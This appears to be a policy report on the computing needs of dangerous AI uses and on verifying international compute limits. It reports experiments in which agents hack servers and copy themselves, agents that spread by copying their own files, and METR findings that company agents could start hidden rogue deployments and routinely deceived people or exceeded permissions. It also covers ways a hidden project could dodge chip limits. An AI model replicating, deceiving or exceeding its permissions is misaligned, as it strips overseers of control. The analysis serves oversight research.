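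Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, after its total quadrupled in each of the previous two years. OpenAI used roughly half of its computing for research and half for inference during 2025. If it used half of its year-end total for inference, it could run about 13 million workers at the earlier ratio. Google DeepMind had about 1.58 million H100-equivalents, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI 615,000. The five companies had just over 6 million in total, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* concludes that most of the world's AI computing probably lies outside companies like these.

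Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, project how many agents AI chips could run, based on the supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory attached to the chips, which limits how many chips manufacturers can make. From projected memory shipments for 2025 through 2027, they calculate how many chips equivalent to NVIDIA's GB300 manufacturers could produce. They estimate that those chips could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents using the most capable current models, or billions using cheaper ones. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, puts the upper bound for cheap models at nearly 2 billion. Li and Bye warn that delays in building data centers could mean these numbers are reached later.

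Karnofsky's several hundred million copies are no longer far-fetched, but they would need a large part of the industry's hardware. At 15 workers per H100-equivalent, 300 million workers need 20 million H100-equivalents, more than three times what the five laboratories had at the end of 2025. OpenAI's computing drew about 1.9 gigawatts at that time, or 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, so 300 million workers would draw about 22 gigawatts. It is hard to believe that hardware drawing this much power could fit into a relatively small space, possibly underground, as Karnofsky suggests a huge population of agents might. A million workers, however, would need about 67,000 H100-equivalents and 73 megawatts, which one large data center could supply.

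The claim that dangerous inference needs a great deal of hardware holds up well for populations of this size. Falling hardware requirements do little to weaken it, because rival populations would grow too.

### A large population can be a small volume

The total output of a population of agents depends on both the number of agents and how much each one does. For example, if someone runs 10,000 fake social media accounts that each write 50 posts a day, and each post is 200 tokens (about 150 words), the network produces 100 million tokens a day, or about 1,160 per second.

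An H100 produces about 1,000 tokens per second in the previous section's worked example, so the network needs one or two chips. Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI imply about 460 tokens per second per chip, in which case the network needs three. The posts would cost $1,000 a day at $10 per million tokens, the price Epoch AI uses for GPT-5's output. The 10,000 accounts together use as many tokens as between 12 and 125 digital workers, based on GPT-5's token use on software tasks.

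An AI agent running a convincing account also has to read the posts it replies to. If each post requires 2,000 tokens of reading, the total rises to about 12,700 tokens per second, which would take 13 H100s at the faster rate and 28 at the slower one. Both chip counts are too high, because a chip can read many tokens at once but must write them one after another. Short posts also don't need the best model. With DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, reading and writing together would occupy between two and three H100s, although holding the model in memory would still take most of an eight-chip server.

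The hypothetical government at the start of this report rented 3,000 H100s to argue with voters. Even if every 10,000 accounts of this kind needed 13 chips, it could run more than 2 million of them. It would need all 3,000 chips only if it wanted millions of accounts or if each agent did far more than post, such as researching individual voters and holding long private conversations with them.

The table gives the number of chips for populations that work harder, at the rate implied by Epoch AI's figures.

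| Work done by each agent | Tokens per agent per day | Chips for 10,000 agents | Chips for 1 million agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake account, writing only | 10,000 | 3 | 250 |
| Digital worker, at the speed of human thought | 240,000 | 60 | 6,000 |
| Digital worker, software tasks, low estimate | 800,000 | 200 | 20,000 |
| Digital worker, software tasks, high estimate | 8 million | 2,000 | 200,000 |

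The same number of agents can thus need three chips or 2,000. A million fake accounts need fewer chips than 10,000 AI software engineers do on the high estimate. Chips probably wouldn't limit a network of fake accounts anyway, because the operator must also obtain the accounts and keep the platform from closing them.

Running ten thousand fake accounts may not be among the gravest harms, and if it isn't, the example doesn't refute the first premise of the argument for large-scale monitoring. But it does show that a harm can need many identities or conversations without needing many chips, so people can't defend the premise, as they often do, by citing those numbers alone. A large population of agents needs a lot of computing power only if each agent does a lot of work, such as programming or research.

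### Agents that copy themselves to other machines

In the cases so far, a person or company provides the chips. A population of agents could also spread by obtaining computing power for itself and installing further copies on it. METR described this possibility in 2024 as "rogue replication", in which agents acquire resources and avoid being shut down. If this happened on a large scale, a great deal of inference might run with no large site and no owner.

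*RepliBench*, a set of tests built by the UK government's AI Security Institute, divides the skills involved into four groups: obtaining a model's weights, obtaining money or computing power, installing the model on new machines, and keeping it running there. In the first results, from 2025, the best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 types of task, and on nine when given the hardest versions. The models did well at using cloud companies' websites and handling cryptocurrency payments. They could not pass identity checks, and they had trouble setting up lasting deployments or obtaining weights protected by realistic security.

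AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* describes the same pattern in newer models, which AISI tested in the third quarter of 2025. The models were better at obtaining money and computing power than at installing copies of themselves and keeping those copies running. AISI adds that even a perfect score would not prove that a model could replicate in the real world, because the tests use simplified environments and measure each skill separately.

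Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, tested whether an AI agent could break into a server, install a working copy of a model and get answers from the copy. They gave the agent one instruction and a deliberately insecure server to attack. Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, copied itself in 33 percent of the runs in which it did not refuse the task. A larger model from the same family did so in 19 percent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which had no access to its own weights and installed the larger Qwen model instead, succeeded in 81 percent. Claude Opus 4, released nine months earlier, had succeeded in 6 percent.

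In a further trial, Qwen3.6-27B was started on one of four machines spread across three continents. The model copied itself to the second machine, that copy attacked the third, and the next copy attacked the fourth. The process took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help.

The experiment shows that the steps can be combined, but it made several of them easy. Each server had a single simple flaw and no defenses, and the agent knew which server to attack. On the open internet, an agent would have to find machines that were insecure and had suitable chips. Air and colleagues think this would probably be the main obstacle, because only a small fraction of servers reachable from the internet have such chips.

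The hardware also limits how large such a population could become. Qwen3.6-27B needs one A100, an older NVIDIA data center chip, and the larger Qwen model needs two H100s, but one copy of a model can serve several agents. An A100 does about a third as much arithmetic as an H100, so at 10 percent utilization it could run about a dozen agents on the smaller model. Ten thousand agents would then occupy more than 800 stolen machines, and a million would occupy more than 80,000. The owners would have reason to notice, since these machines are expensive to buy and run.

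Agents that rented hardware would not have to search for insecure machines. Air and colleagues put the rent of an A100 at $1 to $2 an hour, so each agent would have to earn between 8 and 17 cents an hour to pay its share. That is very little for an agent that can program. But the agents would have to find customers and receive payments, while lawful companies sold the work of better models running on more efficient hardware. Such a population seems more likely to survive at a small size than to grow enough to compete with the industry.

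Both obstacles are weakening for small models. Air and colleagues note that the two smaller models that copied themselves would also fit on a high-end gaming graphics card. If the trend in open-weight models continues, agents will have more machines they can run on and will be more capable once installed. The most capable models would face a higher barrier because they would have to copy their weights out of a company's data center and then find several linked servers powerful enough to run them.

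AI companies have given replication less weight in their safety policies. Anthropic's policy no longer treats it as a trigger for stronger safeguards. OpenAI moved it to a research category in its framework, where it does not delay a model's release. AISI has seen no model attempt to replicate spontaneously in its tests, although success rates on its replication tasks rose from 5 percent to 60 percent between 2023 and 2025.

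### Scattered agents that call hosted models

An agent can also spread without copying the model it runs on. OpenClaw, an open-source program that became popular in early 2026, turns a language model into an agent that keeps working over long periods. The program sends requests to a model, usually one hosted by a large company, and carries out the actions the model returns. A few text files, about 50 kilobytes in total, hold the agent's instructions and personality. To copy itself, the agent only has to copy those files to another computer and start the program there. The essay *Personality self-replicators* argues that agents that spread this way will probably arrive sooner than models that copy their own weights, because copying the files takes much less skill.

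Air and colleagues' larger Qwen model takes up about 119 gigabytes, more than 2 million times as much as the text files. The new computer also needs no AI chip. It does little more than send and receive text, so any cheap rented server is enough.

Ten thousand agents that rely on hosted models might run on 10,000 computers in 50 countries, but nearly all of their inference would take place in the data centers of a few companies. Those companies could stop the agents by refusing their requests, without having to find the computers. An agreement to monitor large data centers would therefore cover these agents in principle, even if each one looked like an ordinary small customer.

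*Personality self-replicators* also says that hosting companies can intervene by shutting down the servers, and payment companies by cutting off the money. It recommends that all three kinds of company prepare before such agents spread, because if the agents' files change slightly from copy to copy, the versions best at surviving would become the most common.

The model companies' control over these agents would end if open-weight models became good enough to replace the hosted ones. According to the essay, only the most sophisticated models could run agents for long periods in early 2026. Open-weight models are only months behind, so the hosted models' advantage may not last long. The agents could then run on chips rented from any company, or on hardware that they themselves controlled.

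The expected harms are also smaller than in Karnofsky's scenario. *Personality self-replicators* compares the agents to computer viruses and expects mainly scams, phishing, spam and wasted computing power. Viruses can also survive attempts to shut them down. In 2021, law enforcement agencies from eight countries seized the servers of a malicious program called Emotet, but it was spreading again within a year. The essay considers agents that carry their own weights more dangerous, because a model that could steal its weights from a well-defended company would also be capable enough to threaten human control in other ways.

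### Unauthorized agents inside AI companies

Agents with access to the best models and the most chips already work inside AI companies. They write code and run experiments, often with permission to start computing jobs. Such an agent could start other agents for a purpose nobody at the company had approved, using model weights and chips already in place.

METR studied this risk from mid-February to mid-March 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to confidential information about how they used and monitored agents. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) defines a rogue deployment as a set of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It concludes that the companies' agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments but could not have made them highly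 robust.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that the agents could not have hidden a deployment of significant scale from an active investigation by the company, or kept one running if the company made shutting it down a high priority. The agents could complete software projects that take experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to check, but they were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent. On hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish or appear to finish. METR knew of no case outside artificial tests in which agents had taken extreme actions to gain lasting power.

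This is the best available evidence on the question because METR saw models and records that outsiders normally cannot. But METR acknowledges that companies could withdraw silently or remove confidential details, and that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither well supported nor important to its conclusions. The findings are also nine months old, and METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

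METR's finding depends on the company looking for unauthorized agents. An outside inspector who only counted chips would miss an unauthorized population, because it adds no hardware. One percent of OpenAI's probable inference capacity at the end of 2025 was about 8,700 H100-equivalents, enough to run about 130,000 digital workers at Epoch AI's median rate. To find such a population, someone would have to compare what the company's chips were doing with what its staff had approved.

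## Automated AI research

Many of the agents inside AI companies work on building the next generation of AI. Of all the dangerous uses of inference, this one best fits the claim that such uses need large, concentrated computing power. It requires many agents doing demanding work, additional chips to test their ideas, and a large cluster to train the resulting model, and one company usually controls all of these.

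Automated AI research is dangerous mainly because of its speed. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, define an intelligence explosion as AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less. They fear that capabilities would then advance faster than society's defenses, that people would lose control of the systems, or that one company or state would gain unchecked power. A group with few chips would normally fall behind the large developers. But if an agreement stopped those developers, a small hidden project would no longer have to advance faster than they do.

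### The research loop

One turn of the loop has six steps.

1. An agent reads the results of earlier experiments and proposes a change, such as a new way of adjusting a model's parameters during training.
2. The agent writes the code for a test.
3. Chips run the test, often by training one small model with the change and one without it.
4. The agent compares the results, drops most ideas and tries the promising ones on larger models.
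5. The developer trains its next model with the changes that worked. Training data may include the agents' own scored attempts at tasks, called rollouts.
6. The new model takes over the research. It may have better ideas than its predecessor, or need less computation, so that the same chips run more copies.

An early example is AlphaEvolve, an agent from Google DeepMind. It found improvements to algorithms that cut the training time of language models by 1 percent, according to Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*

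*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) separates the computing in this loop into inference for the agents, computing for experiments and computing for training, any of which could limit progress. Experiments can easily need more computing than the agents that design them. Chan and colleagues estimate that a researcher's working day corresponds to about 500,000 tokens of model output. At 1,000 tokens per second, the rate in the earlier worked example, an H100 generates that in about eight minutes. Training a test model with 3 billion parameters takes about 10<sup>21</sup> operations by a common rule of thumb, or a month on the same H100. One such experiment therefore uses as much chip time as 5,000 days of agent work. Agents need more computing than this when they read long files, but even a large correction would not close the gap.

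A large developer would have plenty of agents. Chan and colleagues calculate that OpenAI's inference hardware could support the equivalent of about 20 million researchers (range 2 million to 200 million) if expert-level agents cost no more to run than today's models. The leading companies employ thousands of human researchers. Whether adding millions of agents would speed up progress proportionally depends largely on how many experiments they need.

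### The case for acceleration through software alone

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, examines whether better software alone could make AI progress faster and faster once AI can do every task in AI research. It assumes that the number of chips stays constant.

Eth and Davidson start with a toy model in which one agent writes one research paper a month. Two papers double the efficiency of the software, so after two months the same chips run two agents. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two agents need three months, and progress slows down. If it takes three papers, they need a month and a half, and progress speeds up. The outcome depends on whether each doubling takes more or less than twice as much research as the one before.

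They summarize this in a number, r, which is how many times software doubles when the total research ever done doubles. In the model:

time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2<sup>(1/r − 1)</sup>

If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35 percent longer than the last. If r is 3, each takes 37 percent less time, so if the first doubling took a month, the next three would take 19, 12 and 8 days. Even with r at 0.7, software would improve about thirtyfold in the first year if the first doubling took a month.

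Past progress gives some idea of r. Epoch AI's median estimate for image recognition is 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Eth and Davidson adjust upward for improvements that such figures omit, like better ways of using a model after training, and arrive at 1 to 4. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, gives later estimates. Chan and colleagues report their central values as 1.2 to 1.9 across three areas of AI research. If r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. But the 90 percent intervals for two of the three areas extend well below 1.

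All these estimates come from years when computing power was growing quickly, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from more chips. Eth and Davidson therefore lower their estimate to between 0.5 and 2 for constant hardware, which leaves the outcome uncertain.

Eth and Davidson think AI agents could get around a shortage of experiments in several ways. More efficient software reduces the computing power needed for an experiment of a given size. Agents could also test ideas on small models and extrapolate, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. They could plan experiments more carefully, catch bugs before a run and stop it once the answer was clear. They could also focus on work that needs few large experiments, such as fine-tuning (a short additional round of training) or scaffolding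 (the software around a model that lets it use tools and divide up a task). Eth and Davidson accept that relying on these methods would slow progress.

Training time is another obstacle, because the largest runs take months and each generation of agents may have to wait for one to finish. Eth and Davidson expect developers to use part of each efficiency gain to shorten runs, so training time would delay an explosion but probably not prevent it.

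### Whether agents can replace experiments

Economists describe the dispute with the elasticity of substitution (σ), which measures how strongly companies shift from one input to another when relative prices change. If σ is above 1, research labor and computing power are substitutes, and enough labor can make up for a lack of chips. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and a fixed number of chips limits research no matter how many agents work on it.

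In Whitfill and Wu's model, a software-only explosion is plausible if σ is above 1 and the returns to research are high enough. If σ is below 1, an explosion would require ideas to get easier to find as algorithms improve. They consider this unlikely because it would mean that a fixed number of human researchers could cause an explosion on their own.

Skeptics used to take σ from studies of the wider economy. Davidson objects in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* that those studies are only weak evidence about AI research. Whitfill and Wu instead collected data on four AI developers (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and estimated σ from this relationship:

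ln(research computing ÷ staff) = constant + σ × ln(wage ÷ price of computing)

Computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies responded by using far more of it per employee. This baseline version gives a σ of 2.58, which means labor and computing are strong substitutes.

Their other version assumes that researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest models, because a result from a small model may not hold for a large one. It replaces computing power with the number of such experiments a company can afford:

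near-frontier experiments = x × research computing ÷ training computing

Here x is how many times smaller than a full training run an experiment can be and still be informative enough to extrapolate from. If a thousandth of the size is enough, x is 1,000. This version gives a σ of −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, adding researchers without running more experiments would produce no additional research progress.

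The two versions give different results because the baseline version uses the price of an arithmetic operation, while the frontier version uses the price of an experiment of near-frontier size. Between 2014 and 2024, operations became much cheaper, but near-frontier experiments became more expensive because the largest models grew faster than prices fell. Wages became a smaller part of research spending over the same period. In the baseline version, this suggests that companies substituted computing power for labor as computing became cheaper. In the frontier version, companies spent a growing share on experiments even though the price of an experiment was rising faster than wages, which suggests they could not do without them.

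Neither estimate is reliable enough to settle the matter. Whitfill and Wu did not know how much computing each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the company used for training, a figure from a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they warn that the frontier estimate "could be badly wrong" as a result. The baseline estimate is also fragile. It drops to 1.49 if the data start in 2020, and to 0.89 if the price of computing is calculated another way. Whitfill and Wu call these results qualitatively similar, but a value below 1 indicates complements rather than substitutes.

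Much of the disagreement is about whether a useful experiment has a fixed size or must grow with the largest models. If the size is fixed, better algorithms let the same chips run more and more experiments, as Eth and Davidson expect. If an experiment must be a fixed fraction of a full training run, better algorithms do not allow more experiments, because they make the experiment and the full run more efficient by the same factor and developers use that gain to train a more capable model. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed and think only more data can settle the question.

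### How far developers have automated their research

According to Anthropic figures cited by Chan and colleagues, AI wrote a few percent of the company's approved code in January 2025 and more than 80 percent in May 2026. The figures also show that the share of research and development AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 to 26 percent between March and August 2026. The gap between 80 and 26 percent is a reason not to equate writing code with doing research.

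Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. It says AI has automated some parts of the research, but people remain involved.

The following month, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article describes this as AI helping scientists to design, train and debug its successors. The two accounts are compatible, because AI could help in that way without raising the overall pace of progress beyond its earlier trend.

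The largest measured speed-up comes from Anthropic. METR studied the company for 11 weeks, with access to internal data and staff, and found that scores on Anthropic's internal index of model capabilities had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave a range of 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for around 80 percent of the extra speed by October 2026 and judged that faster growth in training computing could not explain the change. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives these figures in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

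In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used METR's figures to estimate that AI alone has sped up progress to 1.7 times its historical pace (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). In August, even the most aggressive version of the group's model had given less than a 4 percent chance of such a speed-up by November. The group now expects that in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down, a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the best human team and no AI. It stresses that making progress 1.7 times faster is harder than making employees 1.7 times more productive.

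According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR saw no bottleneck or steep fall in returns that would stop the acceleration. This is evidence against experiments strictly limiting progress at Anthropic's current scale. It doesn't show what would happen with a fixed number of chips, because Anthropic has been adding hardware, and it is even weaker evidence about a group with a few servers. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, notes that Epoch AI's independent benchmarks had not detected a speed-up as of August 2026.

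Companies do not have to publish how they divide their computing power, and public figures, such as Epoch AI's estimate that OpenAI splits its computing evenly between research and inference, are rough. Dean and Larsen's proposal for auditing computing use gives an invented example in which 64 percent goes to research on capabilities and 19 percent to customers. Chan and colleagues want governments to obtain data on what companies spend on human researchers, experiments and research agents. Those data could replace the one-third share that Whitfill and Wu assume and allow a much better estimate of σ.

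### What a small hidden project could do

Suppose an international agreement has stopped large-scale AI research, and a group secretly continues with 16 H100-equivalents, the limit in MIRI's draft agreement. The group uses half for experiments and half to run agents. The eight used for agents would support about 120 digital workers at Epoch AI's median rate, or about 200 coding agents if the chips are as efficient as the GB300. On H200s, the group might run only 11 agents.

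The other half can do about 10<sup>23</sup> operations in a year at 40 percent utilization, which is realistic for training. That is a thousandth of the computation in a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The table shows how many experiments this allows. The model sizes assume 20 tokens of training text per parameter.

| Operations per experiment | Parameters of the test model | Time on eight H100s | Experiments per year | Share of each of 200 agents |
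|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>19</sup> | 300 million | 52 minutes | 10,000 | 50 per year |
| 10<sup>21</sup> | 3 billion | 3.6 days | 100 | one every two years |
| 10<sup>23</sup> | 30 billion | one year | 1 | one every 200 years |

If Whitfill and Wu's frontier version is right, the hidden group is unlikely to advance the most capable models. Even if experiments a thousandth the size of a full training run are large enough to be useful, the group can run only one a year. A company that trains a model with 10<sup>26</sup> operations and uses a third as much for research can run more than 300. Doubling the group's agents would not help. The group could instead try to improve small models. If the goal is a better 3-billion-parameter model, an experiment with 3 billion parameters is full-size, and the group can run 100 of those. Better small models would make a limit on chips less effective.

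If labor can replace experiments, the group could gain much more. In Eth and Davidson's model, the condition for acceleration does not depend on how many chips the researchers start with. Fewer chips delay the first doubling, but after that the same feedback applies. If 2,000 researchers double the efficiency of software in six months, and output is proportional to their number, 200 equally capable agents would need five years. Each doubling could then let the group run more agents on the same hardware. Keeping a project secret for five years would be hard, though perhaps not for a government.

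The quality of the agents may matter more than their number. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as many tasks that all have to get done, including some that only people can do. Running more copies of an agent does little for the tasks that need people. Chan and colleagues note that agents still cheat, misrepresent their work and fail at some tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6 could not solve some debugging problems that experienced researchers can. A hidden group would probably depend on open-weight models, which trail the best models by several months, and would need skilled people to direct them.

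Agents can already do useful research on well-defined problems, though. In an experiment that IFP describes, Anthropic's models proposed and tested hypotheses on an open problem in AI safety. They improved performance by 97 percent, while two human researchers with a similar amount of time, five to seven days, improved it by 23 percent.

The most promising subject for a small group is probably getting more out of existing models. Forethought's report cites an analysis which found that a single improvement in fine-tuning, prompting or scaffolding often had the same effect in a particular field as five times more training computation, and occasionally a hundred times more. The group could download an open-weight model and try many such improvements on one server.

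### Using small-scale ideas on large clusters

A successful idea may consist of a few pages of text and code, so a group could easily pass it to someone with a large cluster, but it might not work there. Chan and colleagues point out that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains when developers train with a lot of computing power but relatively small gains when they use little. A group limited to small models could overlook the next idea of this kind, or pursue one whose advantage disappears as models grow. Eth and Davidson add that past researchers may have made easy discoveries each time more powerful hardware let them try something new. A group that kept using the same few chips would miss discoveries of this kind.

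Small experiments can still narrow down which ideas to test on a large cluster. The performance of language models often changes predictably with the computation used in training, so agents could test an idea at 10<sup>18</sup>, 10<sup>19</sup> and 10<sup>20</sup> operations and check whether the gain grows or shrinks. Someone would still have to test the best candidates on a large cluster. A government planning to break an agreement could prepare a list of candidates in secret and then take over its own registered data centers. Inspectors watching those sites might detect the final step, but they would have less time to react than if the research had started there.

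A medium-sized dispersed project would be harder to dismiss than one with 16 chips. The hypothetical government with 50 H100s in each of 60 data centers could run 60 research experiments a month, one at each site. Each would be a training run of about 5 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, roughly a two-thousandth the size of a run with 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The experiments can run independently, so the sites don't need fast links between them. The research requires a large amount of computing power under common control, but only the final training run gives a strong reason to put thousands of chips in one place.

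The claim that dangerous AI use needs large-scale computing power is therefore convincing for a project that tries to overtake the leading developers, but much weaker for one that improves small models or prepares ideas for later use.

### Setting thresholds on automated research

Governments could also regulate the research itself. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "pace" automated AI development. IFP considers that term too vague and proposes a two-part definition. Experts would first identify which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, incentives would lead it to move staff and computing power from those activities to other work, such as serving customers, building new applications, or researching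 how to make AI safer and society more resilient.

IFP wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office of the US Department of Commerce, to work out the guidelines with companies and outside experts. The guidelines would include risk thresholds, the human oversight required during automated research, and commitments to take specific measures once a model reaches a certain capability. They would also describe how to move researchers and chips while keeping the companies commercially viable. IFP wants the plan ready in advance because rapid progress might leave too little time to write one, but it is not asking the government to impose any of it yet.

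Anthropic's safety policy, for example, sets such a threshold at progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, if AI is a plausible cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reports that Anthropic said in a stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its study, concludes from the results that Anthropic has already crossed it. METR's overall estimate is a doubling, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times, so reasonable people could disagree about whether Anthropic has met the threshold, even with extensive access to the company.

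This kind of threshold measures what the research achieves, so it would not become outdated just because agents needed fewer chips. But officials can apply it only to organizations they know about. For hidden projects, IFP relies on intelligence agencies. It wants them to devote more effort to Chinese AI companies and develop ways to monitor AI computing without other countries' cooperation. Within the United States, IFP thinks the threat of legal action may already be enough to enforce such rules. An international agreement would probably need better verification, because moving chips from research to serving customers would not change how many chips a company had or where they were.

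## Producing training data in bulk

Developers train new models partly on the outputs of existing ones, so if an agreement limited training but not inference, a developer could shift part of the work of building a model to inference.

### How model outputs become training data

The simplest product is synthetic text. A developer gives a model a web page, asks it to rewrite the page as a tutorial or a list of questions and answers, and adds the result to the text used to train a new model from scratch. The US company Arcee used this method for its largest model. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), a data company generated more than 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text and code, including about 6.5 trillion tokens of rewritten web pages, for a collection of 20 trillion.

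Developers also collect reasoning traces, the steps a model writes before answering. They discard the traces that lead to wrong answers and fine-tune another model to imitate the rest. Training one model on the outputs of another is called distillation, and companies routinely use it to make cheaper versions of their own models.

In reinforcement learning, the model in training produces its own data. It attempts a task many times, a program or a second model scores each attempt, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make the high-scoring behavior more likely. The adjusted model then makes the next set of attempts, or rollouts. Unlike synthetic text, which can be stored for years, rollouts become less useful as the model changes.

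IFP argued in 2025 that these methods had made inference central to developing frontier models, and that US export controls did not yet reflect this. It gave the example of the H20, which NVIDIA was then selling to Chinese companies. The H20 is slow at training, but IFP estimated that it was 20 percent faster than the H100 at inference. A company could therefore generate training data on chips that were too weak to be restricted under the export rules.

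### How long a trillion tokens takes

The earlier worked example had an H100 producing 1,000 tokens per second from a model with 50 billion active parameters. At that rate:

10<sup>12</sup> tokens ÷ 1,000 tokens per second = 10<sup>9</sup> chip-seconds, or about 11,600 chip-days

Ten thousand chips would finish in a little over a day, 100 chips in about four months and 16 chips in two years. OpenAI's systems produce the same amount in about 76 minutes, if Epoch AI's median estimate of 19 trillion tokens a day is right.

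Actual projects suggest that 1,000 tokens per second is too low for synthetic text. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models and datasets, generated over 1 trillion tokens in 90 experiments, using 12.7 chip-years. That is about 2,500 tokens per second per chip, or more if the chip-years include other work. Small models can do the writing, which helps to explain the speed. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026), the paper on these experiments, reports no added benefit from using a model with more than 1 billion parameters to rewrite the text. At Hugging Face's rate, 16 chips would need less than ten months to generate a trillion tokens.

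Useful collections can be much smaller than that. *It's All Training* (2026) describes models trained entirely on synthetic text. Producing the final collection took 6,145 hours of H100 time, which is 16 days on sixteen H100s. The project used a stronger hosted model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, to write about 54 million tokens of examples for training the smaller models that produced the data. At the rate in the worked example, one H100 could generate that many tokens in 15 hours.

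Reinforcement learning needs fewer tokens than training from scratch but more computation for each task. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says a developer needs tens of thousands of tasks. If a model attempts each of 20,000 tasks 50 times and writes 20,000 tokens per attempt, it produces 20 billion tokens in total.

The table uses 1,000 tokens per second except for *It's All Training*, where it uses the reported chip time.

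| Data | Tokens | 10,000 chips | 100 chips | 16 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, invented example | 20 billion | 33 minutes | 2.3 days | 2 weeks |
| Final collection in *It's All Training* | – | 37 minutes | 2.6 days | 16 days |
| Hugging Face's released dataset | 486 billion | 14 hours | 8 weeks | almost a year |
| Worked example | 1 trillion | 28 hours | 4 months | 2 years |
| Synthetic part of Arcee's collection | 8 trillion | 9 days | 2.5 years | 16 years |

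A group with 16 chips could therefore produce enough data to fine-tune a model or train a small one, but producing the synthetic part of a collection like Arcee's would take too long to be useful, even at two or three times the assumed speed.

The choice of chip could change this. The H20 does about 15 percent as much 16-bit arithmetic as an H100, so an agreement with limits based on arithmetic would allow a group about 107 H20s for every 16 H100s. If each H20 were 20 percent faster than an H100 at inference, the 107 H20s would produce a trillion tokens in three months instead of two years. The real gain would be smaller, because a group generating text in bulk can use large batches, which make arithmetic matter more than memory speed. Even so, a limit based only on arithmetic is poorly suited to this use.

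A limit on training would miss the computing used to write training data. That share of a project's computing depends on the sizes of the model that writes the data and the model that trains on it. Training takes about six operations per token for each active parameter and writing takes two, but utilization is about 40 percent in training and only 10 percent for writing in the worked example. With these figures, a model needs about a third more chip time to write a text than a model of the same size needs to train on it once. If a 1-billion-parameter model writes for one with 50 billion active parameters, the writing takes less than 3 percent as much chip time as the training.

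*It's All Training* is close to the first case. The project, including development, used 10,804 chip-hours to generate text and 4,936 to train models. A rule that counted only training would have covered less than a third of the project's computing.

### Why the chips can be far apart

Two chips that are rewriting different web pages don't need to exchange data. The hypothetical government with 50 H100s in each of 60 data centers could produce a trillion tokens in about four days. At two bytes per token, each site would have to send out only about 100 kilobytes per second, and the full dataset would take up 2 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

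IFP considered a similar possibility for a pending Chinese order of 1.3 million H20s. To stay below US limits on supercomputers, the buyers would have had to divide the chips among about 500 data centers. IFP thought this unlikely because AI data centers benefit so much from size. That is a good reason to expect companies to build large sites when they are free to choose, but a weaker one for someone who only wants to generate text and avoid inspection. Each of the 500 sites would still have more than 2,000 chips, enough to run large models efficiently.

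Training requires far more communication between servers than generating text does, so researchers have proposed using this difference to check for training. Inspectors would limit the speed of the connections between servers so that they could answer requests but not train a large model together. For *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) built a prototype under the supervision of Aaron Scher, the lead author of MIRI's draft agreement. They connected two servers, each with two A100s, and measured the traffic between them. Training produced 1 to 3 gigabytes per second, while generating text produced about 10 kilobytes per second.

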